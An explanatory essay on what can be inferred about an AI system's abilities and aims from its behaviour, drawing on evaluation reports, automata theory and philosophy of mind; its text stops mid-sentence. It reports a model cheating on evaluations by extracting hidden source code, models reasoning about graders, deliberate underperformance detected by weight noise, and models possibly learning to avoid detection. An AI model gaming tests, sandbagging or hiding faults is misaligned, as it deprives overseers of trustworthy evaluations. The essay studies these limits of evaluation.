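# What can be inferred about a fast-learning or highly capable AI from its behaviour

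## What an outside observer sees and wants to know

People who use, test or regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system mostly judge it by behavioural signals, which are anything an observer can record without examining the system's internals. These include what it writes and does, how long it takes, any reasoning it displays and its test scores. From these signals the observer tries to infer the internal process, meaning the computation that turns an input into an output, including what the system represents and what it aims at. An engineer can look up how ordinary software works because a programmer wrote it down, but nobody wrote down the workings of a modern AI system. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "AI is grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and even they cannot fully describe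 the result.

A user asks an assistant a question and sees nothing for nine seconds. The assistant then writes "wait" and gives a correct answer. At least five explanations fit what the user saw, and several of them can be true at once. Most people would conclude, as they would about a person, that the assistant was thinking, noticed a mistake and fixed it, and they may be right.

- The problem was hard, and the model wrote a long stretch of reasoning out of sight. If so, the delay should grow with harder versions of the question and shrink with easier ones. A count of the hidden text would help more. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives that count to programmers who build on its models, and it runs from a few hundred units of text to tens of thousands.
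- The server was busy. The same question would then come back sooner at a quieter hour, and the count of hidden text would be small for so long a wait.
- "Wait" is a habit of style. Anyone who collects a few hundred replies can check whether the word turns up before trivial answers as often as before difficult ones. An observer with control over the model's text could also delete the word and see whether the rest changes.
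- The answer was already settled before the word appeared. This is plausible for strong models: *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that this OpenAI model solves, half the time and with no written reasoning, tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The obvious check is to ask again with the reasoning switched off. A correct answer would show that the model could do without the reasoning, though it might still have relied on it the first time.
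- The model guessed that someone was testing it and took extra care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for written reasoning about how a grader will judge the work. An observer could put the same question in a setting that looks like everyday use and compare, or read the hidden reasoning for signs of the guess.

Students of animal behaviour met this problem long ago. Kozzy Voudouris, in an essay for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, retells an 1892 story of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch with a paw. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied the humans of the house, or learned the movements by trial and error. Watching her open the same door again would not help much, but changing the door slightly would, because a cat that understands latches should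 still manage it, while a cat with a fixed routine probably would not. The checks on the nine-second reply likewise change one circumstance for which the explanations predict different behaviour. Such checks can rule out many explanations, although formal results show that behaviour alone cannot always identify a single process.

### How a language model produces text

The assistant in the example is a language model with some software around it. The model reads and writes tokens, the units the software cuts text into. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word.

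To write a reply, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. In symbols, each round computes

p(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. If a model wrote 80 tokens a second (an assumed speed, for illustration), nine seconds would leave room for 720 tokens, or some 540 words that the user never saw.

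The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the network inside such a model as layers of simple connected units, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. In a model that handles images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations depend on the input and disappear after use unless someone stores them.

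Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples, from which a text model learns to predict the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying examples, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward can be based on human preferences, or on an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that a program runs. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

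Any of these stages could have put the "wait" into the nine-second reply. People write the word often, so pretraining alone might supply it. The examples chosen for fine-tuning may have contained it. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened it because replies containing it succeeded more often, which could happen even if the word itself didn't help and only appeared near text that did.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the "text so far" in the formula above, so the reasoning can improve what the model writes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and fluently justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil,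 coffee beans and a candle, found that two of them fitted badly, and settled on the coffee bean. The example illustrates why developers have models reason in writing. The wrong answer came with an explanation just as confident as the right one, so a confident explanation doesn't show an observer that the answer is correct.

### Who sees what

An observer with more access can test more of the five explanations, and users of commercial products have the least access. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Many of the models return no reasoning text unless the programmer asks for it, and then they return a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning and an optional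 summary. So if the user in the example read "wait" in a summary, the word may have come from a model that had no part in solving the problem. The simplest way to check whether the answer was already settled is to switch the reasoning off, but users cannot always do this, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both reject such requests.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the chain of thought mainly so that nobody would be pressured to train it to look presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, does return its raw reasoning, although OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises programmers to show their own users a summary. Someone who runs such a model at home has better access to it than most professional evaluators have to the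 leading commercial systems.

Outside evaluators usually see more than users do, but only for a short time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get "black-box" access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, and that they get days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "White-box" access covers the whole system, including its activations and the ability to fine-tune it. "Grey-box" access lies between the two and might include the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which means contextual information about the system.

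Outside evaluators typically work under limits. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the finished model and read its raw chain of thought, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that evaluators who see only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, miss what happened earlier in development.

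Outside evaluators have begun to get more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even with more access, the evidence can be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, a broader question than what happened inside one reply. METR found that much of the non-public evidence still had several plausible readings, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

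The developer has the weights, checkpoints, training data and server logs. To investigate the nine-second reply, its staff could check the server load, read the full reasoning, run the question again while recording activations, and search earlier checkpoints for when the "wait" habit appeared. Even so, they may not be able to recover exactly what the model computed the first time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that operators rarely keep activations, and that a second run may differ from the first because tokens are chosen partly at random. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can compare logs and instructions but cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can test whether corrupted training data caused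 the behaviour. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer the cause indirectly, and should be less confident in the result.

### Four things to infer

Observers also differ in what they want to find out, and a signal that answers one question can be nearly worthless for another.

Observers often want to know what the system can do. The correct answer in the example is good evidence that the assistant can solve that question, at least once and given nine seconds. A wrong answer would have been weaker evidence of inability, since a system can fail for other reasons. Successes need checking too. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures,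 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

What the system knows is a separate matter. Knowledge here means information the system holds and can use, whether or not it states it. The assistant may have seen the exact question in its training data, in which case the correct answer shows memory more than skill. It may also have information that does not appear in its reply, such as a good idea of whether the user is a customer or an examiner.

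An observer may instead ask how the system computes its answer. Voudouris describes a test in which a character sees a closed bag that holds popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Several language models correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate, which suggested that they could reason about other people's beliefs. Researchers then made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn, but the models still answered "chocolate". Those were earlier models, and current ones may well pass. The case shows that a correct answer can come from a method that fails when a relevant detail changes.

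An AI's aims are the hardest thing to infer from its behaviour. Pachocki separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set for it, from value alignment, whether it holds to broader principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. A correct reply to an ordinary question is slight evidence of goal alignment and almost none of value alignment. An assistant that wanted to help the user would have given the same reply as one that wanted a high grade. Good conduct over a long period is ambiguous in the same way. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

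### Two kinds of fast learning

"The system learns fast" can refer to training or to learning within a conversation. Training changes the weights, which are θ in the formula for the next token. Learning within a conversation is any improvement that comes from the text accumulated in that conversation while the weights stay fixed. For example, a user might invent a code and show the assistant three examples, after which it gets a fourth right. The assistant will not know the code in a new conversation unless the software has saved notes and feeds them back in.

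Either kind of learning can be quick. Pretraining takes weeks or months, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal, illustrates learning within a conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, as Brian Buntz (2026) reported in the trade magazine *R&D World*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Much of the shortfall under the standard set-up was therefore due to the model losing its earlier reasoning, and an observer who knew only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

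The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse from outside. If an assistant seems better on Tuesday than on Monday, the provider may have updated its weights, which sometimes happens without an announcement, or the weights may be the same and the text may now include Monday's notes. A single good reply could also be due to luck in the choice of tokens. A developer can compare checkpoints to see whether the weights changed, but this can't reveal learning within a conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Evidence of that learning is in the full text the model read and in its activations at the time.

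## Why behaviour does not settle which process produced it

### Experiments on a sealed machine

Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" uses thought experiments to study what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter supplies an input, and the machine moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the input. Its output depends only on its current state. The experimenter records the inputs and outputs and tries to infer the states and the rules for moving between them.

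Take two boxes, each with a lamp and two buttons marked a and b. In the first box nothing connects the buttons to the lamp, which stays dark, so one state is enough to describe it. The second box counts how many times in a row someone has pressed a, and at the fourth press it lights its lamp for good. It needs five states:

| State | Lamp | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
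| 0 | dark | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | dark | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | dark | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | lit | 4 | 4 |

Someone who resets the boxes before each trial and tries every sequence of one, two or three presses will run 14 trials and see two dark lamps every time. Of the 16 sequences of four presses, only a, a, a, a distinguishes the boxes. For any k, if the second box is built to light up at press k + 1, the boxes agree on every sequence of up to k presses and can differ at k + 1. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

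The difficulty disappears if the experimenter knows that neither box has more than n states. The states of both boxes, at most 2n in total, can be sorted into groups whose members no test so far can tell apart. Before anyone presses a button, there are two groups, lit and dark. (If the lamp looked the same in every state, the boxes would never differ.) Testing with one press, then two, and so on can only split these groups further. Once an extra press splits no group, longer sequences won't either, because the presses after the first can separate only states that the sequences already tried can separate. Until then, each extra press adds at least one group. There are at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 presses, and two boxes that agree on every sequence of that length will always agree. For boxes with at most five states, that means eight presses, or 256 sequences.

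The limit on the number of states has to come from something other than the experiment, such as knowing how much memory a box contains. A language model's developer has this kind of information, but the resulting limit is too large to be useful. The model's next output depends on all the text so far, so every different text may put it in a different state. With 100,000 possible tokens (a round figure, for illustration), there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens. If the model also picks its tokens partly at random, an observer has to repeat each trial and gets a probability rather than a definite answer. Phillips's *Computability and Probabilistic machines* quotes Moore's statement that his machines are strictly deterministic and that he would not attempt the probabilistic case.

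Two machines can respond identically to every input and still work differently inside. Suppose a lamp is lit whenever its button has been pressed an odd number of times. A two-state switch can do this, and so can a four-state counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two, although the counter stores information that the switch does not. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a less obvious pair, with ten states each. These machines also respond identically to every input, but there is no way to match up their states so that one machine's steps mirror the other's. The paper also proves that for any behaviour there is a smallest machine that produces it, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

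Statisticians call a property identifiable if enough observations of the available kind would determine it uniquely. In Moore's setting, with a limit on the number of states, the machine's complete behaviour and the smallest machine that could have produced it are both identifiable. The actual machine is identifiable only if there is reason to think it has no more states than it needs, and nobody has such a reason for a trained neural network.

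### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of this in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He was defending psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. Block imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation of some fixed length, say an hour, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass as a person for the full hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. Konigsberg (2026) concludes more generally in *Beyond Behavior* that a large enough table of stored replies could produce whatever behaviour someone proposes as the mark of intelligence.

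Nobody could build Block's machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a 100-word conversation would already have 10^100 possible versions, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, but an imaginary case is enough for his argument because it concerns what the word "intelligent" means.

A real system's size limits which processes could produce its behaviour. A model with a trillion weights cannot store 10^100 conversations, so if it copes well with conversations drawn at random from a set that large, it must compute most of its replies from something far more compact than a lookup table. Many compact processes remain possible, including mixtures of partial memory and rules of thumb, such as the methods that failed when researchers made the popcorn bag transparent.

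### One behaviour, three sets of aims

A system's aims are harder to infer than its states, because an observer has to work out both what the aims are and how well the system pursues them. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formalised this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

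A policy, π, describes an agent's behaviour by listing what the agent would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, scores each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner, p, is a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including any systematic mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if p(R) = π.

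For any policy whatever, let R(s, a) be 1 if a is the action that π takes in situation s, and 0 if it is some other action. At least three explanations then fit:

- A rational planner always takes the action with the highest score. Given R, it produces π.
- An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest score. Given −R, it also produces π, because the action that π takes now scores −1 and all the others score 0.
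- An indifferent planner ignores the reward and carries out π regardless. It produces π from a reward that is zero everywhere.

One of these agents wants R, one wants the opposite and one wants nothing. Yet all three would act identically in every situation, including situations that never arise, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

Scientists choosing between rival explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a planner and a reward also yields the policy π, since one can run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three explanations above are about as simple as an explanation can be, because each adds only a few fixed lines to that program. These lines compare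 two actions, pick the highest score or change a sign.

A true account of a person would probably be longer than all three, because it would contain the person's real wishes and habits of error, which is more information than the policy alone. Even if the true account is short, reversing the sign of both its reward and its planner gives an account with the opposite wishes that is only a line or two longer, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

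Modest assumptions about the agent restore much of the inference. Suppose an observer assumes that the agent makes mistakes but leans towards what it wants, so that it takes each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where β is some positive number. An anti-rational agent would have a negative β and an indifferent one a β of zero, so the assumption excludes both. If the agent takes option A eight times as often as B, and B twice as often as C, then

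β(R(A) − R(B)) = ln 8 and β(R(B) − R(C)) = ln 2.

Since ln 8 is three times ln 2, the gap in value between A and B is three times the gap between B and C. The observer has inferred the relative strength of the agent's preferences from frequencies alone.

People routinely make assumptions about one another's aims, for instance that a player in a chess tournament is trying to win. The player's behaviour alone cannot confirm this, because it fits equally well with a player who is trying to lose and is bad at it. An AI system's developers know what they rewarded in training, which makes some aims more likely than others. But the same rewards could produce either an assistant that wants to help or one that wants a high grade.

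### What an evaluator can't tell apart

Evaluators have long accepted that a test can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. They have usually explained this by saying that nobody had tried hard enough to bring the ability out. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (October 2026) added the explanation that an evaluator, whether a person or a program, cannot mark two things differently if they look the same to it.

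Mahran's theory rests on giving each agent a partition of the possible inputs. The partition divides the inputs into groups, called cells, so that every input belongs to exactly one. Two inputs share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart, so its reply can depend only on the cell. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often neither of two agents is sharper, because each separates a pair that the other does not.

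In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are solutions to a problem. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution with the same digit. The evaluator shows a solution to an examinee and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the one it showed.

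One examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer. Each can respond to every input with a valid solution that has the right digit. Their replies are then identical on all 20 inputs, so the evaluator cannot tell which of them notices bad reasoning. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. It must give the same reply to a valid solution ending in 3 as to one ending in 8, so it is certain to fail on one of them.

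The general proof works the same way. A system that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can work out which of the evaluator's categories an input falls into, ignore anything else it has noticed, and reply as an agent that draws only the evaluator's distinctions would. A system that misses one of those distinctions can't imitate such an agent, because it can't respond to a difference it hasn't noticed. Passing the test therefore shows that the system draws at least the evaluator's distinctions, but not whether it draws more. If the testing is exhaustive, an evaluator who treats every failure as a sign of concealment will accuse every honestly weaker system and miss every exact imitator.

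Several things can distinguish a capable system from the simpler agent it resembles, though a sharper evaluator helps less than one might expect. An evaluator who reads the reasoning lets a cooperative examinee prove that it reads the reasoning too. But an uncooperative examinee can still fail on every flawed solution, as one that never looks at the reasoning would. The evaluator can detect this imitation only by noticing an imperfection in it, and even then learns that the system differs from the simpler agent, but not why.

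Evidence that the system does not control is more useful than behaviour. Examples are a log it cannot write to and, to the extent that it cannot shape them, its activations. Changing the system can also work, because Mahran's theorem applies only to a fixed system. Mahran cites an experiment in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in models instructed to underperform, it significantly raised scores in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability.

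Mahran's result has narrower practical reach than it may seem to have. It establishes that a suitable imitation exists. Whether a given system could compute it, or would try, is a separate matter. A system that imitated a weaker one on every possible input would also never use its extra ability, so the case to worry about is an imitation that covers only the inputs used for testing, or one whose departures the evaluator cannot see. (A separate theorem deals with systems that detect tests.)

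The floor is also less informative than it sounds. Any system that can copy its input separates all inputs in Mahran's sense, whether or not it understands them, and language models copy very well. The theory also assumes exact cells, while real systems distinguish some inputs only partially and reply partly at random. But Mahran shows that randomness causes little trouble for detecting weaknesses. An examinee that can't tell two inputs apart has at most a one in four chance of giving acceptable replies to both by luck. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance that every reply is acceptable is at most 1 in 4^m.

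### Predicting a stronger player

A system that conceals nothing can also be too capable for an observer to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this "Vingean uncertainty" after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot realistically portray characters much more intelligent than themselves. A club chess player cannot reliably predict a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and would be equally strong. The club player can still predict with great confidence who will win a game between them.

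Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about the moves.

Individual actions therefore become harder to interpret as a system gets stronger. A chess sacrifice that looks pointless is probably a blunder if a beginner made it and probably not if a grandmaster did, and the player's record is much better evidence than a weak observer's opinion of the move. Where outcomes are easy to check, such as whether a program runs, a record of results is good evidence of competence even if nobody can follow the steps. But a record predicts future results only if the observer knows what the player is trying to achieve. If a grandmaster has accepted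 money to lose, the rating predicts the wrong result, which is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The record also doesn't show which method a player uses, since one player may reach a given rating by calculating deeply and another by memorising a huge number of openings.

### Does a claim about cognition need evidence of mechanism?

People who accept all these results still disagree about whether behaviour can justify saying that a machine understands or reasons. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner could not tell its conversation from a person's. He answered the objection that there might be nothing behind the words by saying that nobody can inspect other people's minds either.

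Konigsberg thinks this answer treats two situations as one. When a person reports a pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has nerves, a body that can be injured, a childhood in which they learned what pain is, and ancestors for whom pain was useful. These facts support the inference from the words to the feeling, and a machine's words come without that support. He compares AI testing to psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, when behaviourists refused to discuss internal processes and so could not explain much of what they most wanted to explain. His "post-behaviourist" approach requires evidence about both a system's behaviour and the process behind it to support a claim that the system reasons.

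Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, reached a similar view by examining a well-known study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, tasks inspired by psychological research. They concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that such tests work on children and crows because of what scientists already know about them. When a crow bends a piece of straw and uses it to get food out of a bottle, evolutionary biology and the study of crow brains make it reasonable to suppose that the crow is doing something like human problem-solving. A language model has a different substrate and has been trained on a vast quantity of human text, so skilled mimicry is a serious alternative explanation. Grzankowski thinks there are signs that language models may be intelligent,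 but that those signs are in their internal workings.

In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf also call for studies of mechanism alongside behavioural experiments, partly to be fair to the models. A model may fail a test because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. It may also succeed by a method that no human uses but that is still competent.

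In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) draw conclusions from behaviour and see no need to know the mechanism first. If ChatGPT correctly names the capital of France when asked, they treat this as an observation that it understood the question. Understanding and answering normally go with knowledge, beliefs and goals, so they infer that ChatGPT has those too. They point out that human beings are also black boxes, and that people find out what their friends know by talking to them, without examining their neurons.

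They claim that behaviour is evidence of a mind, not that a mind consists in behaving a certain way, so Block's table does not worry them. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife has good reason to suspect him, even though he might be innocent. A sceptic would have to name a feature that the table lacks, show that having a mind requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

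This is a good answer to Block, but it does not fully answer Konigsberg and Grzankowski, who object that nobody knows how strong the evidence is. A correct answer supports "it understands" only to the extent that things without understanding would seldom give the same answer, and how seldom is disputed for machines trained on human text. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are superb at detecting minds and almost never mistake a tree or a pavement for a thinker. But trees and pavements can't talk, and people built up that record in a world where nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Even ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist, made some users feel understood.

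Evidence of mechanism can't be necessary in every case, because people understood one another for thousands of years before anyone could examine a living brain. They knew nothing about mechanism, but they could see that others had bodies and childhoods like their own, which is part of the support that Konigsberg describes. Evidence of mechanism becomes more important when less of this other background knowledge is available.

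Cappelen and Dever also doubt that mechanism would settle the matter. A person may speak grammatically by means of quick shortcuts that they acquired by checking them against the rules of the language. A scientist who recorded the speaker's brain in mid-sentence would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, although there is a good sense in which the speaker follows them. Conversely, researchers may find a part of an image-recognition network that responds most strongly to pictures resembling a dog's snout. They still need a reason to say that this part represents snouts, since it was the researchers who recognised a snout in the picture. Disabling the part and watching whether the network still recognises dogs would show that it matters for the task, which is more than the picture shows, though it wouldn't prove what the part represents. (It is a further question whether an internal explanation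 is itself unique.)

People who disagree philosophically about what an AI's behaviour shows often disagree less in practice. Cappelen and Dever describe asking Claude how many results are possible in a race between four people if exactly two of them tie. Claude correctly answers 36. There are six ways to choose the pair who tie and, for each choice, six ways to order the pair and the other two runners. Cappelen and Dever treat the answer as a sign of reasoning, while granting that a memorised answer would look the same. Anyone who suspects memory can ask about five runners, for which the answer is 240, and then about six. Looking inside the model becomes worthwhile when the remaining explanations predict the same answer to every question that anyone can practically ask.

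### Is behaviour worthless without theory?

Some critics of AI testing are stricter than Konigsberg or Grzankowski. Because people readily see minds where there are none, these critics do not count behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system makes the ability plausible. One such feature might be "symbol grounding", a connection between words and the things they stand for. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, identifies this rule in several influential criticisms of language models and tests it with probability theory.

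Let H be the hypothesis that a system has some ability, such as understanding language. Let E be success at a task, and let A be the presence of the theoretical feature. Rushing translates the rule into four conditions:

1. Success alone changes nothing: Pr(H | E) = Pr(H).
2. If the feature is present, success supports the ability: Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A).
3. If the feature is absent, failure counts against the ability: Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A).
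4. Given success, the feature makes the ability more likely: Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E).

From these it follows that Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E). In other words, failing the task makes it more likely that the system has the feature. An example with invented numbers shows how this comes about:

| Result | Chance of A | Chance of H with A | Chance of H without A | Overall chance of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
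| Success | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Failure | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

Success makes the ability more likely whether or not the system has the feature. But the first condition requires the overall chance of the ability to stay at 40%, which is possible only if success makes the feature less likely, in this case a third as likely as after a failure. Rushing points out that a dustbin would then become a better candidate for symbol grounding by not answering our questions, while a student would become a worse one by answering them.

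A defender of the rule might claim instead that behaviour without theory is only very weak evidence. Suppose that success raises the probability of the ability by a tiny amount ε. The difference between its probability after success and after failure is then ε divided by the probability of failure, Pr(not E). If ε is 0.01 and failure has a probability of one half, the difference is only 0.02, which Rushing regards as so close to no evidence that the absurd conclusion will usually still follow. The difference can be substantial only if failure was very unlikely. A 2% chance of failure would make the difference 0.5, but the observer must then have expected nearly every system to succeed, which is an odd thing to believe about sophisticated behaviour.

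This second argument is much less convincing than the first, because a defender can avoid both outcomes by holding that the feature is rare and that success is almost no evidence of the ability without it. Suppose the chance of the feature is 2% after success and 1% after failure. Among systems with the feature, the chance of the ability is 90% after success and 50% after failure. Among systems without it, the chance is 5.1% after success and 5% after failure. The overall chance of the ability is then about 6.8% after success and 5.5% after failure. Success is therefore weak evidence overall but strong evidence once the feature is known to be present, and it makes the feature more likely, as common sense requires. So the strict rule fails, but the cautious version is coherent for anyone who has grounds for those numbers. Whether anyone has such grounds for current language models is an empirical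 question.

Rushing proposes dropping both forms of the rule. He recommends that observers list the processes that might have produced the behaviour, then judge how probable each one is and how strongly it predicts what they saw. They would then revise both their verdict on the system and their confidence in the theories. If a system succeeded at something a theory of cognition had ruled out, that would be evidence against the theory as well as evidence that the system has the ability.

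The test with the bag of popcorn illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Suppose an observer considers two explanations of a model's answers equally likely: the model works out what the character can see, or it matches the question to a familiar story. Under both explanations the model should pass the standard version, so success there barely changes the odds. On the version with the transparent bag, the model might succeed nine times in ten under the first explanation and only twice in ten under the second. One failure on that version would then lower the probability of the first explanation from 50% to about 11%.

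## What a pause before an answer can show

### Response times in people

Psychologists have inferred mental processes from response times since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders devised the subtraction method. In an invented example, a person needs 200 milliseconds to press a button when a lamp lights up. If the lamp can be red or green and the person must press only for red, the time rises to 240 milliseconds. If each colour has its own button, it rises to 290. Telling the colours apart then seems to take 40 milliseconds, and choosing between the buttons another 50.

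The method assumes that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged. Someone who has to watch for a colour may also prepare the finger movement less fully, and the 40 milliseconds would then include the resulting delay. The experimenter also has to know which steps each task requires.

Harder problems usually take people longer. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, students spent an average of 9 seconds on easy science problems and got 96% right, compared with 35 seconds and 74% on hard ones. But people also slow down when they are being careful, which should make them more accurate.

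The drift-diffusion model covers both cases. It describes a choice between two options as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, while random noise of size σ pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the total reaches +a, which is the right answer, or −a, which is the wrong one. A clearer question has a higher v, and a more cautious person has a higher a. The model gives

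mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/σ²)

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/σ²))

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. Raising a makes answers slower and more accurate. Lowering v makes them slower and less accurate.

Two people can have about the same average answer time even if they differ in how clear their question is, how much evidence they require and how often they are wrong. If σ is 1 and Ada has a clear question (v = 1) and boundaries at ±1, her mean time is tanh(1), or about 0.76 seconds, and she is wrong 12% of the time. Ben has a less clear question (v = 0.5) but settles for less evidence, with boundaries at about ±0.90. His mean time is 1.8 × tanh(0.45), also about 0.76 seconds, and he is wrong 29% of the time.

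Their error rates do. If T is the mean time and p the error rate, the two formulas can be rearranged (still with σ = 1) into

a/v = T / (1 − 2p) and av = ½ ln((1 − p)/p).

For Ben, a/v is about 1.8 and av is about 0.45. Multiplying them gives a² = 0.81, so a is 0.9 and v is 0.5. If the model is right, time and accuracy together are enough to identify both a and v. Time and accuracy have to be measured over many answers, though, because a single answer has no error rate.

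Real response times include reading, attention and hand movement as well as the decision, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*. Averages can also mix different processes. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* reports simulations of people working out what a speaker meant. On average, correct answers came sooner for complex problems than for simple ones, because some of the simulated people quickly gave up, guessed, and happened to be right.

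### Where a chatbot's delay comes from

A psychologist in a laboratory can at least be sure that the volunteer is working on the question. A chatbot's delay includes time in which the model does nothing. Up to the first visible word, it is roughly

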